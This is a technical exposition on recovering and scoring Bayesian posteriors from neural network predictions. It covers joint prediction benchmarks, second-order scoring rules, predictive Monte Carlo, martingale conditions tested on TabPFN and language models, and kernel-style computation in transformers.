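*The Neural Testbed*, released in 2021 and revised in 2022, measures how much this matters for trained networks. In each problem, a small random neural network labels points in a plane with one of two classes. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, then predicts the labels of new points, singly and ten at a time. The loss is the divergence of its predictions from those of someone who knew the labelling network, which here plays the role of $\theta$. Unlike a prior-fitted network, every method trains a new network for each dataset.

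The seven methods performed almost equally well on single labels, with losses from 0.122 to 0.130. On ten labels together, their losses ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. A plain network had a loss of 1.367, and three popular ways of representing uncertainty did about the same: averaging an ensemble of separately trained networks (1.356), randomly switching off parts of a network (1.347) and learning a simple distribution over the weights (1.375). A method that treats ten labels as independent should have about ten times its single-label loss, or roughly 1.3, so these three seem to have captured almost none of the dependence between labels.

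A Markov chain Monte Carlo method had the lowest loss but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. Adding a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble, which keeps the members different where data are scarce, left the single-label loss at about 0.13 but reduced the ten-label loss from 1.356 to 1.015.

The team then had every method except the compute-intensive Monte Carlo one choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown payouts. Total regret after 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the ten-label loss but not significantly with the single-label loss. The comparison covers only six methods on artificial problems, but the pattern held when the team changed the size of the labelling network and the type of its units.

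Not everyone found joint scores this informative. Wang and co-workers, in a 2021 paper quoted by Wen and colleagues, wrote that joint likelihoods "provide little new information beyond marginal likelihoods" in practice. The choice of test inputs probably explains much of the disagreement. Ten high-dimensional inputs picked at random rarely resemble one another, so knowing the label of one helps little in predicting the label of another. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that showing a difference might take a very large number of random inputs, and use a special sampling scheme instead.

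More recent evidence comes from drug discovery, where chemists choose a batch of molecules to make and test together. A batch of near-identical molecules is risky because they tend to fail together, and only a joint prediction captures this risk. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, compared several networks with an epistemic index. On artificial test functions, the networks had similar losses on single outcomes but clearly different losses on joint ones. In a partly synthetic screening task, the type with the best joint predictions then found the most potent molecules fastest, and it needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy strategy to match that strategy's best find.

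### Why single outcomes cannot reward an honest posterior

One proposed fix is to have the network output a distribution over the coin's bias and train it on the same data as before. Researchers call this a *second-order* prediction because it is a distribution over probabilities. Several methods, often called "evidential deep learning", train networks to make such predictions from datasets with one label per input.

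Log loss works for ordinary predictions because it is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting their actual probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss seems to do the same for second-order predictions.

The coin shows why. Let $L(\hat{Q}, y)$ be any loss for reporting the distribution $\hat{Q}$ over the bias and then observing one toss $y$, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the forecaster's actual posterior has mean $m$, the expected loss is

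$$m\,L(\hat{Q}, 1) + (1-m)\,L(\hat{Q}, 0).$$

The expected loss depends on the posterior only through its mean. Two forecasters with posteriors Beta(2, 2) and Beta(6, 6), which both have mean 1/2, face the same expected loss for every possible report. If Beta(2, 2) is the best report for the first, it is also the best report for the second, who would have to misstate their posterior to make it. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network would fix this.

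Bengs and colleagues state their theorems more strongly, saying that under certain conditions on the loss, an honest report cannot even tie for best. This seems too strong for coins. The squared difference between the outcome and the mean of the reported distribution appears to meet their first set of conditions, but under that loss an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. The practical conclusion is unaffected, because training on a loss with such ties does not push a network toward the right spread.

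Evidential methods do produce a definite spread, but its width depends on how heavily designers weight a penalty term. A common loss averages the log loss over the reported distribution. For a coin with $m = 1/2$, this loss is 0.833 for a reported Beta(2, 2), 0.737 for Beta(6, 6), and 0.693 for certainty that the bias is exactly 1/2. The loss favours certainty whatever the true posterior is, so designers add a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution.

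Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to scoring a distribution over probabilities against an outcome instead of a probability. Observed probabilities would solve the problem, but they argue that such data cannot exist because each real input has one fixed distribution of outcomes. They conclude that learning a distribution over probabilities requires a prior. Simulated tasks provide both the probabilities and a prior, so the training loss in neural posterior estimation can favor the correct posterior.

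### Predicting pairs

Another way around this problem does not require knowing $\theta$. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network on two independent answers to each question, such as labels from two people for the same image. The network predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as an extra input, which they call letting the network "cheat". If the network already had the correct distribution of answers, seeing one answer would not improve its prediction of the other, so the size of the shift in its prediction measures what it did not know about that distribution.

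The measure for an answer $y$ is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big],$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer when the first was also $y$. For heads after 1 head in 2 tosses, this is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05, the variance of Beta(2, 2). It is 0 for the known fair coin and 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides. Ordinary log loss on pairs is strictly proper for the distribution of pairs, and that distribution contains the variance. The network therefore has an incentive to get the spread right even though no single outcome could provide one.

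Johnson and colleagues prove a general version. If a network is calibrated on pairs, then across all the inputs it treats alike, the true probabilities have exactly the mean and covariance that its pair predictions imply. They call this *second-order calibration*, and it permits statements about individual cases. When a calibrated network assigns heads a probability of 50 percent with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95 percent of such coins have a bias within 0.1 of 1/2. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also relies on two labels per input and interprets the variance of a calibrated predictor as epistemic uncertainty.

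The image test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures. More than 50 people labelled each picture, so the true distribution of human answers is approximately known. For an ensemble of eight networks, the average estimated variance, summed over the ten classes, was 0.014, but the actual squared error was 0.053. The better of two networks trained on pairs was as accurate as the ensemble, and its estimated variance was 0.054 against an actual error of 0.052. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by scrambling part of each picture and adding classes. The ensemble's error almost tripled, to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network's estimated variance was 0.153, and its error was 0.150.

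They also trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as that a given digit is even. Many true statements are possible for each digit, so a true statement can have a low probability. The ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$ is better for detecting false statements, since it stays near 1 when a statement is improbable only because many others are also true. Filtering by this ratio let the model give more answers with fewer falsehoods than filtering by probability. The ratio should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly after malformed statements, so the network was not fully calibrated.

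Most datasets contain only one answer per question, and collecting a second can be expensive, but simulated tasks can supply many. A Bayes-filtered transformer, for example, trains on many tosses of each coin. Its log loss on tosses 33 and 34 together equals its log loss on toss 33 plus its log loss on toss 34 given toss 33, so standard training already rewards it for correct joint predictions.

Joint predictions for pairs of tosses determine the mean and variance of the posterior but not its shape. A posterior that puts equal probability on a coin bias of 0.276 and 0.724 has the same mean and variance as Beta(2, 2). The two assign the same probability to every result of up to three tosses and first differ at four, where the probability of four heads is 0.140 under the two-valued posterior and 0.143 under Beta(2, 2). Each additional toss in a joint prediction fixes one more moment of the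 posterior, and for exchangeable sequences the whole predictive rule determines the posterior completely. This allows *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty using predictions alone.

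## Recovering the posterior from a sequence of predictions

After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the coin network outputs 0.176 as the probability of heads on the next toss. It also outputs a probability after any continuation of that sequence, and anyone with access to the network can collect these predictions. Together they determine a posterior over the coin's bias if they are consistent with each other in the way exact Bayesian predictions are, but the predictions of trained networks often aren't quite consistent.

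### From predictions to a unique prior

Multiplying one-step predictions gives the probability $P(x_{1:n})$ of any finite sequence. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a rule that supplies a prediction after every finite context determines exactly one probability law over infinite sequences. Even a badly trained network determines such a law if it accepts contexts of any length.

*De Finetti's theorem* requires more, namely that the law be exchangeable. For a coin, there is then exactly one distribution $\pi$ over biases such that

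$$P(x_{1:n}) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

for every $n$ and every sequence with $h$ heads. The tosses behave as if someone had drawn a bias from $\pi$ and then tossed a coin with that bias. For other kinds of data, a whole distribution over observations takes the place of the bias. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states the theorem for transformers and notes that it applies only to those whose own law is exchangeable.

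A run of heads shows why there is only one such $\pi$. Under the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$, the probability of $k$ heads in a row is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\cdots\times\tfrac{k}{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{k+1}.$$

The theorem implies that this equals the average of $\theta^k$ under $\pi$. The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has these averages for every $k$, and no other distribution on that interval does. So the prior implied by the rule is uniform, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after any context.

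The theorem applies only to infinite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The two draws are exchangeable, but the probability of two reds is 0, whereas it would be 1/4 if the draws were independent. For two flips of a coin with unknown bias, the corresponding difference is the variance of the bias, which can't be negative, but here the difference is −1/4. Exchangeable predictions on short sequences therefore don't guarantee that a network has an implicit posterior. We also have to assume something about how its predictions would continue on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

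In an infinite exchangeable sequence of coin tosses, the coin's bias equals the long-run share of heads, so anyone who saw the whole sequence would know the bias. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, conclude that uncertainty about the latent concept is the same as uncertainty about the rest of the sequence. A network that can generate the rest of the sequence can therefore sample from its implicit posterior. They call this observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti.

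### Letting the network continue the sequence

*Predictive Monte Carlo*, a procedure due to Fortini and Petrone, puts this into practice. For the coin it works as follows:

1. Give the network the 32 tosses and read off its probability of heads.
2. Draw a random outcome with that probability and add it to the context.
3. Repeat until the network has supplied $N$ further tosses.
4. Record the share of heads in the whole sequence. This is one approximate sample of the bias.
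5. Go back to the original 32 tosses and start again, until there are enough samples for a histogram.

The samples differ because chance outcomes early in a run affect the later ones. If toss 33 is a head, the predicted probability of heads on toss 34 rises to 0.200, and if it is a tail, it falls to 0.171. Each run settles near its own value, and under the exact rule these values follow Beta(6, 28). A network that also predicted 0.176 for toss 33 but never changed its prediction afterwards would produce runs that all settled near 0.176, so the histogram would be a spike. Starting the runs from an empty context instead gives the implicit prior.

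Each run has to stop after a finite number of tosses, and stopping early makes the histogram too narrow. Under the exact rule, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.0565 if each run adds 100 tosses and 0.0635 if it adds 1,000, compared with 0.0644 for Beta(6, 28). A thousand runs of 1,000 tosses take a million predictions.

### Recovered posteriors in three kinds of task

Aswadi and colleagues applied the procedure to transformers trained on three families of tasks:

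- In the first, the network sees balls drawn with replacement from an urn with 12 colours, and the latent is the share of each colour.
- The second is linear regression with eight inputs, where the latent is the vector of coefficients. The network predicts only the outputs, so the experimenters drew fresh inputs at each step of a run and fitted a least-squares regression to the completed sequence.
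- The third consists of Markov chains, sequences in which each item depends on the one before. The latent is a table of the probabilities of moving between ten states, and the experimenters estimated it by counting the moves in each run.

Markov chains are not exchangeable, because reordering the items changes which item follows which. But sequences with the same starting state and the same number of each transition have equal probability. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for processes with this property, which holds if the process keeps returning to every state.

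For each network, Aswadi and colleagues drew a fixed number of tasks from a broad prior and trained the network only on those tasks. With eight tasks, the correct prior puts probability 1/8 on each. They call the posterior under this prior "memorizing" and the posterior under the broad prior "generalizing". A network trained on few tasks should have the memorizing posterior, because it minimises the training loss.

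The recovered prior matched the training prior with eight tasks for urns and regression and four for Markov chains. The recovered posterior matched the memorizing one after contexts from the training tasks. If a network's law were exactly exchangeable, a matching prior would guarantee a matching posterior, so the posterior match is mainly evidence that the predictions remain coherent after those contexts.

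As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior toward the generalizing one. Other researchers had already seen this shift by comparing predictions. With urns, at the context length Aswadi and colleagues used, the shift was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the networks' predictions. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first came close to the generalizing posterior and later in training moved toward the memorizing one.

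When the context came from a task outside the training set, the recovered posterior still resembled the memorizing one for urns and, less clearly, for Markov chains, but for regression it matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations and can't tell which is right. After such contexts, the network may have a posterior that differs from both references, or its distribution over sequences may be too far from exchangeable for the samples to represent a posterior at all. Either is plausible, since such contexts hardly ever occur in training on eight tasks, so the loss barely constrains the network's predictions after them.

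### Can two posteriors share all their predictions?

Aswadi and colleagues favor comparing posteriors rather than predictions, arguing that distinct posteriors can produce identical predictions. This claim seems to contradict de Finetti's theorem, under which an exchangeable predictive rule has only one posterior after each context of positive probability. It also seems to conflict with their own method, predictive Monte Carlo, which uses only predictions and so would produce the same histogram for two networks that gave the same predictions after every context.

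The claim is true of point predictions and of limited sets of contexts. Their example is a regression with two coefficients and one observation. Two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so the best single guess for a new output is the same under both. At one new input, though, the predictive distribution has one peak under the first prior and two under the second, so comparing the full distributions would reveal the difference.

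With a coin, the prediction is only a posterior mean, so differences between posteriors can take longer to appear. For example, Beta(2, 2) and an equal split between biases of 0.276 and 0.724 give similar predictions after three heads, 0.714 and 0.700, but after 20 heads they give 0.917 and 0.724. The difference is largest in contexts that rarely occur, and an average over typical short contexts could easily miss it. Predictive Monte Carlo reveals such differences because it follows the predictions through long continuations.

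### Estimating the variance from past changes

Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, estimate the spread of the posterior without generating any continuations. They look at how much the prediction moved as the existing data came in. Let $p_k$ be the prediction after $k$ observations and $\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$ the change caused by observation $k$. Their formula for the posterior variance is

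$$\frac{V_n}{n}, \qquad V_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2\Delta_k^2.$$

The reasoning starts from the future. Suppose the predictions eventually settle at some limit, which for the coin is its bias. Under exact Bayesian prediction, the expected change at every step is zero, so changes at different steps are uncorrelated. The variance of the limit is then the sum of the expected squares of all the changes still to come. If a typical change shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, then $k^2\Delta_k^2$ averages out to some constant $V$, and the remaining sum is

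$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{V}{k^2} \approx \frac{V}{n}.$$

The future changes are unobserved, but the past ones provide an estimate $V_n$ of $V$. The *predictive central limit theorem* gives conditions under which the posterior of the limit is approximately normal, with the current prediction as its mean and $V_n/n$ as its variance.

For the coin, we can work out each change exactly. Toss $k$ moves the prediction by

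$$\Delta_k = \frac{x_k - p_{k-1}}{k+2},$$

where $x_k$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Hence $k^2\Delta_k^2$ is close to $(x_k - p_{k-1})^2$ for large $k$, and its average approaches the variance of a single toss, $\theta(1-\theta)$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, the usual large-sample variance for an unknown proportion. With only 32 tosses the approximation is rough. Averaged over all orders of the 5 heads and 27 tails, the formula gives a variance of 0.0033, compared with an exact 0.0042.

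TabPFN, the prior-fitted network for tables, needs to make only one prediction for each prefix of the data, so 1,000 rows take 1,000 predictions. The order of the rows affects how the predictions change but carries no information, so Fortini and colleagues shuffled the rows. They then checked how often 95 percent bands contained the true probabilities in three kinds of simulated data. At single points, coverage was between 87 and 97 percent with 200 rows and at least 98 percent with 1,000. For bands meant to contain the true probabilities at a whole set of points at once, coverage was lower with 200 rows, falling to 48 percent in one case, but was at least 96 percent with 1,000.

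These figures support using the bands in practice. They are weaker evidence that the bands describe TabPFN's implicit posterior, because coverage compares the bands with the true process, not with what the network's predictions imply. High coverage can also result from bands that are too wide.

In two artificial classification problems, TabPFN gave every class about the same probability at points far from the data, and the method attributed nearly all of this uncertainty to randomness in the labels. A person would probably say instead that the network lacks data there. But TabPFN's predictions hardly changed as it received more rows, and the formula gives the same result for a prediction that stays at 1/2 as for a coin known to be fair. In a simpler logistic regression, however, the method found the most epistemic uncertainty far from the data.

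### When predictions drift

Both methods assume that the network expects no change in its own prediction. More precisely, if we average the next prediction over the possible outcomes, weighted by the network's own probabilities, we should get the current prediction back. This is the *martingale condition*:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}] = p_n.$$

For the coin, 0.176 × 0.200 + 0.824 × 0.171 equals 0.176, up to rounding. Suppose instead that a network outputs 0.176 but would output 0.21 after a head and 0.18 after a tail. Weighted the same way, these average 0.185, so the prediction will rise on average without any new data from the coin. The same 32 tosses then give different estimates of the coin's bias, depending on how far ahead the network predicts.

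For yes-or-no data, the condition holds exactly when the network gives heads-then-tails the same probability as tails-then-heads for the next two tosses. If the network also ignores the order of the tosses already in its context, we can swap any two neighbouring tosses, and therefore reorder the whole sequence, without changing its probability. Exchangeability requires both properties, so TabPFN's design, which ignores the order of its rows, isn't enough to guarantee it. A network that ignores order could still give heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.7 after one head and 0.4 after one tail. It would then give heads-then-tails a probability of 0.15 and tails-then-heads 0.20.

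The martingale condition is also not enough on its own. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that a rule can satisfy it and still depend on the order of the observations. For example, a rule might always move its prediction 3 percent of the way toward the latest toss. It satisfies the condition exactly, because a toss drawn from the prediction equals the prediction on average. But recent tosses count more than old ones, so order matters. If we generate tosses from the rule's own predictions, they eventually become all heads or all tails. If the prediction starts at 0.176, they end in all heads 17.6 percent of the time and in all tails otherwise. Few people would believe this of an ordinary coin after 32 mixed tosses.

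The condition does guarantee that the predictions converge. In 2023, Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker introduced the name *martingale posterior* for the distribution of the limit given the data so far. The name also covers the distribution of a quantity computed from that limit. When the predictions come from Bayes' rule, the martingale posterior equals the ordinary posterior. The moving-average rule also has a martingale posterior, which puts all its probability on biases of 0 and 1, but the rule's predictions don't follow from any prior over biases.

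### Tests on TabPFN

Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN's predictions violate the martingale condition. They therefore used TabPFN only for the first prediction and made all later ones with a simpler rule that satisfies the condition, as Ng, Fong and colleagues recount in *TabMGP* (2026).

Ng and colleagues used TabPFN throughout. Their method adds rows to a table, usually 500, drawing each new row's inputs from the existing rows and its label from TabPFN. It then fits a linear or logistic regression to the extended table. The fitted coefficients are one sample from a posterior over the best-fitting coefficients, which need not correspond to anything in the causal graphs that generated TabPFN's training data.

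They tested this in 30 settings, 19 of them with real data. In linear regression, joint 95 percent regions contained the correct coefficients in 90 to 100 percent of trials. In logistic regression, coverage was between 87 and 100 percent on real data but fell as low as 78 percent on simulated data. The average distance between the original and the extended fit levelled off within 500 added rows in most settings and within 1,000 in the slower ones. The method is slow, taking 70 to 200 seconds per sample.

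Ng and colleagues also looked at a weaker condition, which Battiston and Cappello (2025) proposed in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*. It allows some drift as long as a bound on the drift shrinks to zero. TabPFN appeared to violate this condition too, but its coverage was good, so Ng and colleagues conclude that the known conditions are stricter than necessary. That may be right, but good coverage in 30 settings can't show that the limit exists.

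Fortini and colleagues first relied on a different relaxation, the *quasi-martingale* condition, under which the expected sizes of all the drifts must have a finite sum. Their tests on TabPFN were inconclusive because random simulation error obscured the drift. They later retitled the paper *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* and replaced the quasi-martingale condition with "signed" conditions, which let upward and downward drifts cancel. To compute the drift exactly, they trained two coin networks, one for 600 steps and one for 50,000. Both were consistent with the signed conditions, though the first showed some remaining drift. Neither met the stronger quasi-martingale condition, which the original variance formula requires.

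| Condition | What it requires | Results on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale | No expected change at any step | TabPFN violates it, according to Nagler and Rügamer |
| Almost conditionally identically distributed | A bound on the drift that shrinks to zero | TabPFN appears to depart from it, according to Ng and colleagues |
| Quasi-martingale | Drifts whose expected sizes have a finite sum | Inconclusive for TabPFN; two coin networks fail the stronger version, according to Fortini and colleagues |
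| Signed | Remaining drifts that add up to ever less, counting ups against downs | Two coin networks are consistent with it; nobody has tested TabPFN |

The variance formula also assumes that changes shrink in proportion to $1/k$. This holds for the coin, but Fortini and colleagues could not estimate the rate for TabPFN, so they had to assume it.

### Tests on language models

Language models are a harder case because nobody trained them on exchangeable sequences from a known prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all first released in 2023 or earlier. They gave each model 50 coin flips and repeatedly had it generate either 25 or 100 more. If the martingale condition holds, the share of heads, averaged across runs, should be the same at every generated position.

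With 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 further flips, models fell outside that range more often. All the models except GPT-3.5 also clearly failed when the data were numbers from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about symptoms and a disease. In another test, the spread of the generated samples should have narrowed at a known rate as the models saw more flips, but it narrowed too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

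Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data but, as they point out, the failures in long runs have a mundane explanation. A model with a 1 percent chance at each step of switching to some other behaviour, such as starting a new pattern of text, will do so at least once in 63 percent of runs of 100 steps. They therefore concentrate on short runs, where the coin results are fairly favourable to the models.

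Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer the same question repeatedly, keeping the earlier answers in the context, and recorded the exact probabilities of the options at each step. On commonsense questions, Llama 3.1's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Adding a few independently sampled answers to the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the models to make their earlier predictions match their later ones.

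Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures make it hard to accept their view that the distribution at which a model settles is its "true" one. Llama 3.1 got 78 percent of the commonsense questions right when asked directly, but the distributions it reached by repeated answering, without the sampled answers in the prompt, were right only 50 percent of the time. With five sampled answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78 percent. A model that copies its own recent answers would also settle, like the moving-average rule, but the resulting distribution would not reflect anything it had inferred about the question. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale condition is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and they found that satisfying it more closely did not always improve calibration.

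Forecasts made at the same time must also be coherent with each other. If a model gives a stock a 0.6 chance of rising and a 0.5 chance of not rising, a trader can sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 1 if it wins. The trader collects 1.10 and pays out 1 either way. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*, and de Finetti showed that forecasts are safe from it only if they obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest guaranteed profit against language models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold.

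This failure is different from drift. A language model always defines one coherent probability distribution over text, because it multiplies next-word probabilities. But the forecasts it gives in answer to separate prompts are not probabilities of events under that distribution, and they need not be consistent with each other.

Some incoherence comes from the architecture, and designers can reduce it. Ye and colleagues compared three ways of making a transformer treat its observations as exchangeable: shuffling the training data, adding a penalty to the loss, and restricting which positions attention can use. The restriction worked best. In one test, it approximated the true posterior much better with 41 times fewer parameters.

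### What remains when the condition fails

If a network's predictions drift but still converge, their limit has a distribution given the data, and predictive Monte Carlo can still sample from it. But the network's current prediction is no longer the mean of that distribution. Battiston and Cappello prove that, under their weaker condition, predictions for observations further ahead approach the mean. In the drifting example above, the probability of heads on toss 33 is 0.176, while the posterior mean might be 0.185 or higher. The next-toss prediction and the long-run distribution then no longer belong to the same Bayesian model, so one would have to choose between them.

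If the predictions never converge, they have no limit, so there is no distribution over limits to recover. We can still plot a histogram of the finished runs, but its shape depends on when the runs stop. Ng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the samples have stabilised, and treating the result with caution if they have not.

A third possibility is that the network is close to an exact Bayesian predictor without being one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a language model can violate exchangeability and still have a total log loss close to the Bayesian one. But small prediction errors can accumulate over a run and lead to larger errors in the recovered posterior. Suppose a coin network's average amortization error, starting from the 32 tosses, is 0.0001 per toss, a fifteenth of the error from predicting 5/32. Over 100 tosses, the total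 divergence from the exact Bayesian distribution is 0.01. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that any probability estimated from an unlimited number of such runs is within about 0.07 of its exact value. Over 1,000 tosses, the total divergence is 0.1 and the bound rises to about 0.22.

These are worst cases, and the coin network's histogram was accurate, but they limit how much one can learn from longer runs. Short runs give a histogram that is too narrow even for a perfect network, and long runs give an imperfect network more chances to drift. When the prior is known, as in the experiments of Aswadi and colleagues, one can compare the histogram with the correct posterior. There is usually no correct posterior to compare it with for TabPFN or a language model, and a histogram that looks reasonable could come from a coherent predictive rule or from errors that happen to cancel.

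## Whether good prediction requires storing the posterior

Even an accurate histogram from predictive Monte Carlo doesn't show whether the network holds a posterior while it computes its predictions. Exactly Bayesian predictions are averages over the posterior, but a network can compute them without holding the posterior, as a regression with two data points shows.

### Two ways to compute one prediction

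Suppose the label of an input $x$ is $wx$ plus noise with variance 1. The weight $w$ is the latent task parameter, and its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the query is $x = 1$.

One way to get the prediction is to compute the posterior over $w$ first, which is normal for this model. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the prior precision plus the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Its mean is the sum of each input times its label, divided by the precision, which gives (1 × 1 + 2 × 3)/6 = 7/6. The posterior is therefore N(7/6, 1/6). At the query, $wx$ equals $w$, so the prediction before noise has the same distribution.

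The other way makes no use of a distribution over $w$ given the data. Before any data arrive, the noiseless labels at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $k(x, x') = xx'$. This function is a *kernel*, and it measures how much the label at one input tells us about the label at another. Between the query and the two data inputs, the kernel gives $\mathbf{k} = (1, 2)$. The two observed labels, noise included, have the covariance matrix

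$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\mathbf{y} = (1, 3)$ for the labels, the standard formulas give

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 = \tfrac{7}{6}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(1,1) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k} = 1 - \tfrac{5}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The results are identical, but the second calculation only compares inputs with one another and takes a weighted sum of the labels.

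In this example the output equals the posterior only because there is one weight and the query is 1. With eight inputs per row, the posterior over the weights has 8 means and 36 variances and covariances, while the prediction for one query still has one mean and one variance. Working out the whole posterior from such predictions would take 36 well-chosen queries. The kernel method also must use the data again for every new query, while someone who has computed the posterior can discard the data.

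### A transformer that compares the query with the data

Transformers can carry out the kernel calculation. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that predicts with Gaussian processes, of which the regression above is a special case. Attention scores how well pairs of items match, and in this construction those scores are the kernel's values.

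Their transformer avoids inverting the matrix $K$. It keeps a running estimate $u(x)$ for each data point and for the query, all starting at 0, and each layer updates them by

$$u_{\text{new}}(x) = (1 - \eta\sigma^2)\,u(x) + \eta\sum_i k(x_i, x)\,\big(v_i - u(x_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\eta$ a step size. If the $v_i$ are the labels, the estimate at the query approaches the predictive mean. If they are the kernel values between the data and the query, it approaches the amount by which the data reduce the variance. The network runs both calculations side by side, and a small final network turns the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of bins.

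For the two data points above and a step size of 0.1, the mean after one, two and three updates is 0.7, 0.98 and 1.092, approaching 1.167. The variance is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.22, approaching 0.167. Each layer multiplies both errors by 0.4. Kang and colleagues prove that the error falls exponentially with depth in general, so a deep enough network of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the exact prediction without a posterior over weights.

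This establishes what a transformer could do. Kang and colleagues note that ordinary training need not find the same solution, but they also trained networks with some freedom to depart from it. The error fell as they added layers. Among networks trained on 64 to 128 data points, those with unnormalized attention scores made large errors on larger and smaller datasets, as expected from a repeated update with a step size suited to one range. (In the example, any step size above 1/3 makes the estimates diverge.) However, the trained networks kept much of the structure of the construction, so these results are weak evidence about what TabPFN does.

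The result also depends on whether the data points can attend to the query. In the construction, they do so in the first layer, and all later computation serves that query alone. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies transformers in which the data points cannot attend to the query. The query has access only to a pooled summary of the data points, so the summary has to work for any query. For the regression above, the sums 7 (inputs times labels) and 5 (squared inputs) would be enough, and they determine the posterior N(7/6, 1/6). Raj and Reddy describe the layers of such a network as narrowing down the latent task step by step. With a normal prior, one layer can extract everything useful, but with a prior shaped like a branching tree, later layers do better if what they extract depends on what earlier layers extracted.

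### Predicting one step and predicting the whole future

The regression required only one prediction, whereas a network that predicts at every step of a long sequence may need more information for later predictions than for the current one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit, as in 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. An observer who starts watching at a random moment has to infer the position in the cycle from the symbols.

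Suppose the observer has seen "10". Either the 1 was the fixed 1 and the 0 was the random bit, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 was the fixed 0. These are equally probable, so the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. A 1 always follows the fixed 0, and a random bit follows the fixed 1, so the symbol after next is 0 with probability 1/4. If the observer has seen "01" instead, both symbols must be the fixed ones, so the next symbol is the random bit and the one after it is 0.

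| Symbols seen | What comes next: fixed 0, fixed 1, random bit | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In every row, the observer needs only the number 1/2 to predict the next symbol, but that number is not sufficient for predicting the next two. A *predictive state* is a summary of the past that is sufficient for the whole future, meaning that it determines the probability of every future sequence. *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi, 2004) describes how to build the smallest one. The method groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities to all future sequences and keeps only the group's label. Any other sufficient summary determines this label, so no smaller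 summary is sufficient.

The latent variable here is the position in the cycle, which changes with every symbol, unlike a latent task parameter. The distribution over positions is therefore not a posterior over tasks, although Bayes' rule updates it in much the same way. More flips of a coin always narrow the posterior over its bias in the long run, but in many processes the uncertainty never goes away because the hidden state keeps changing.

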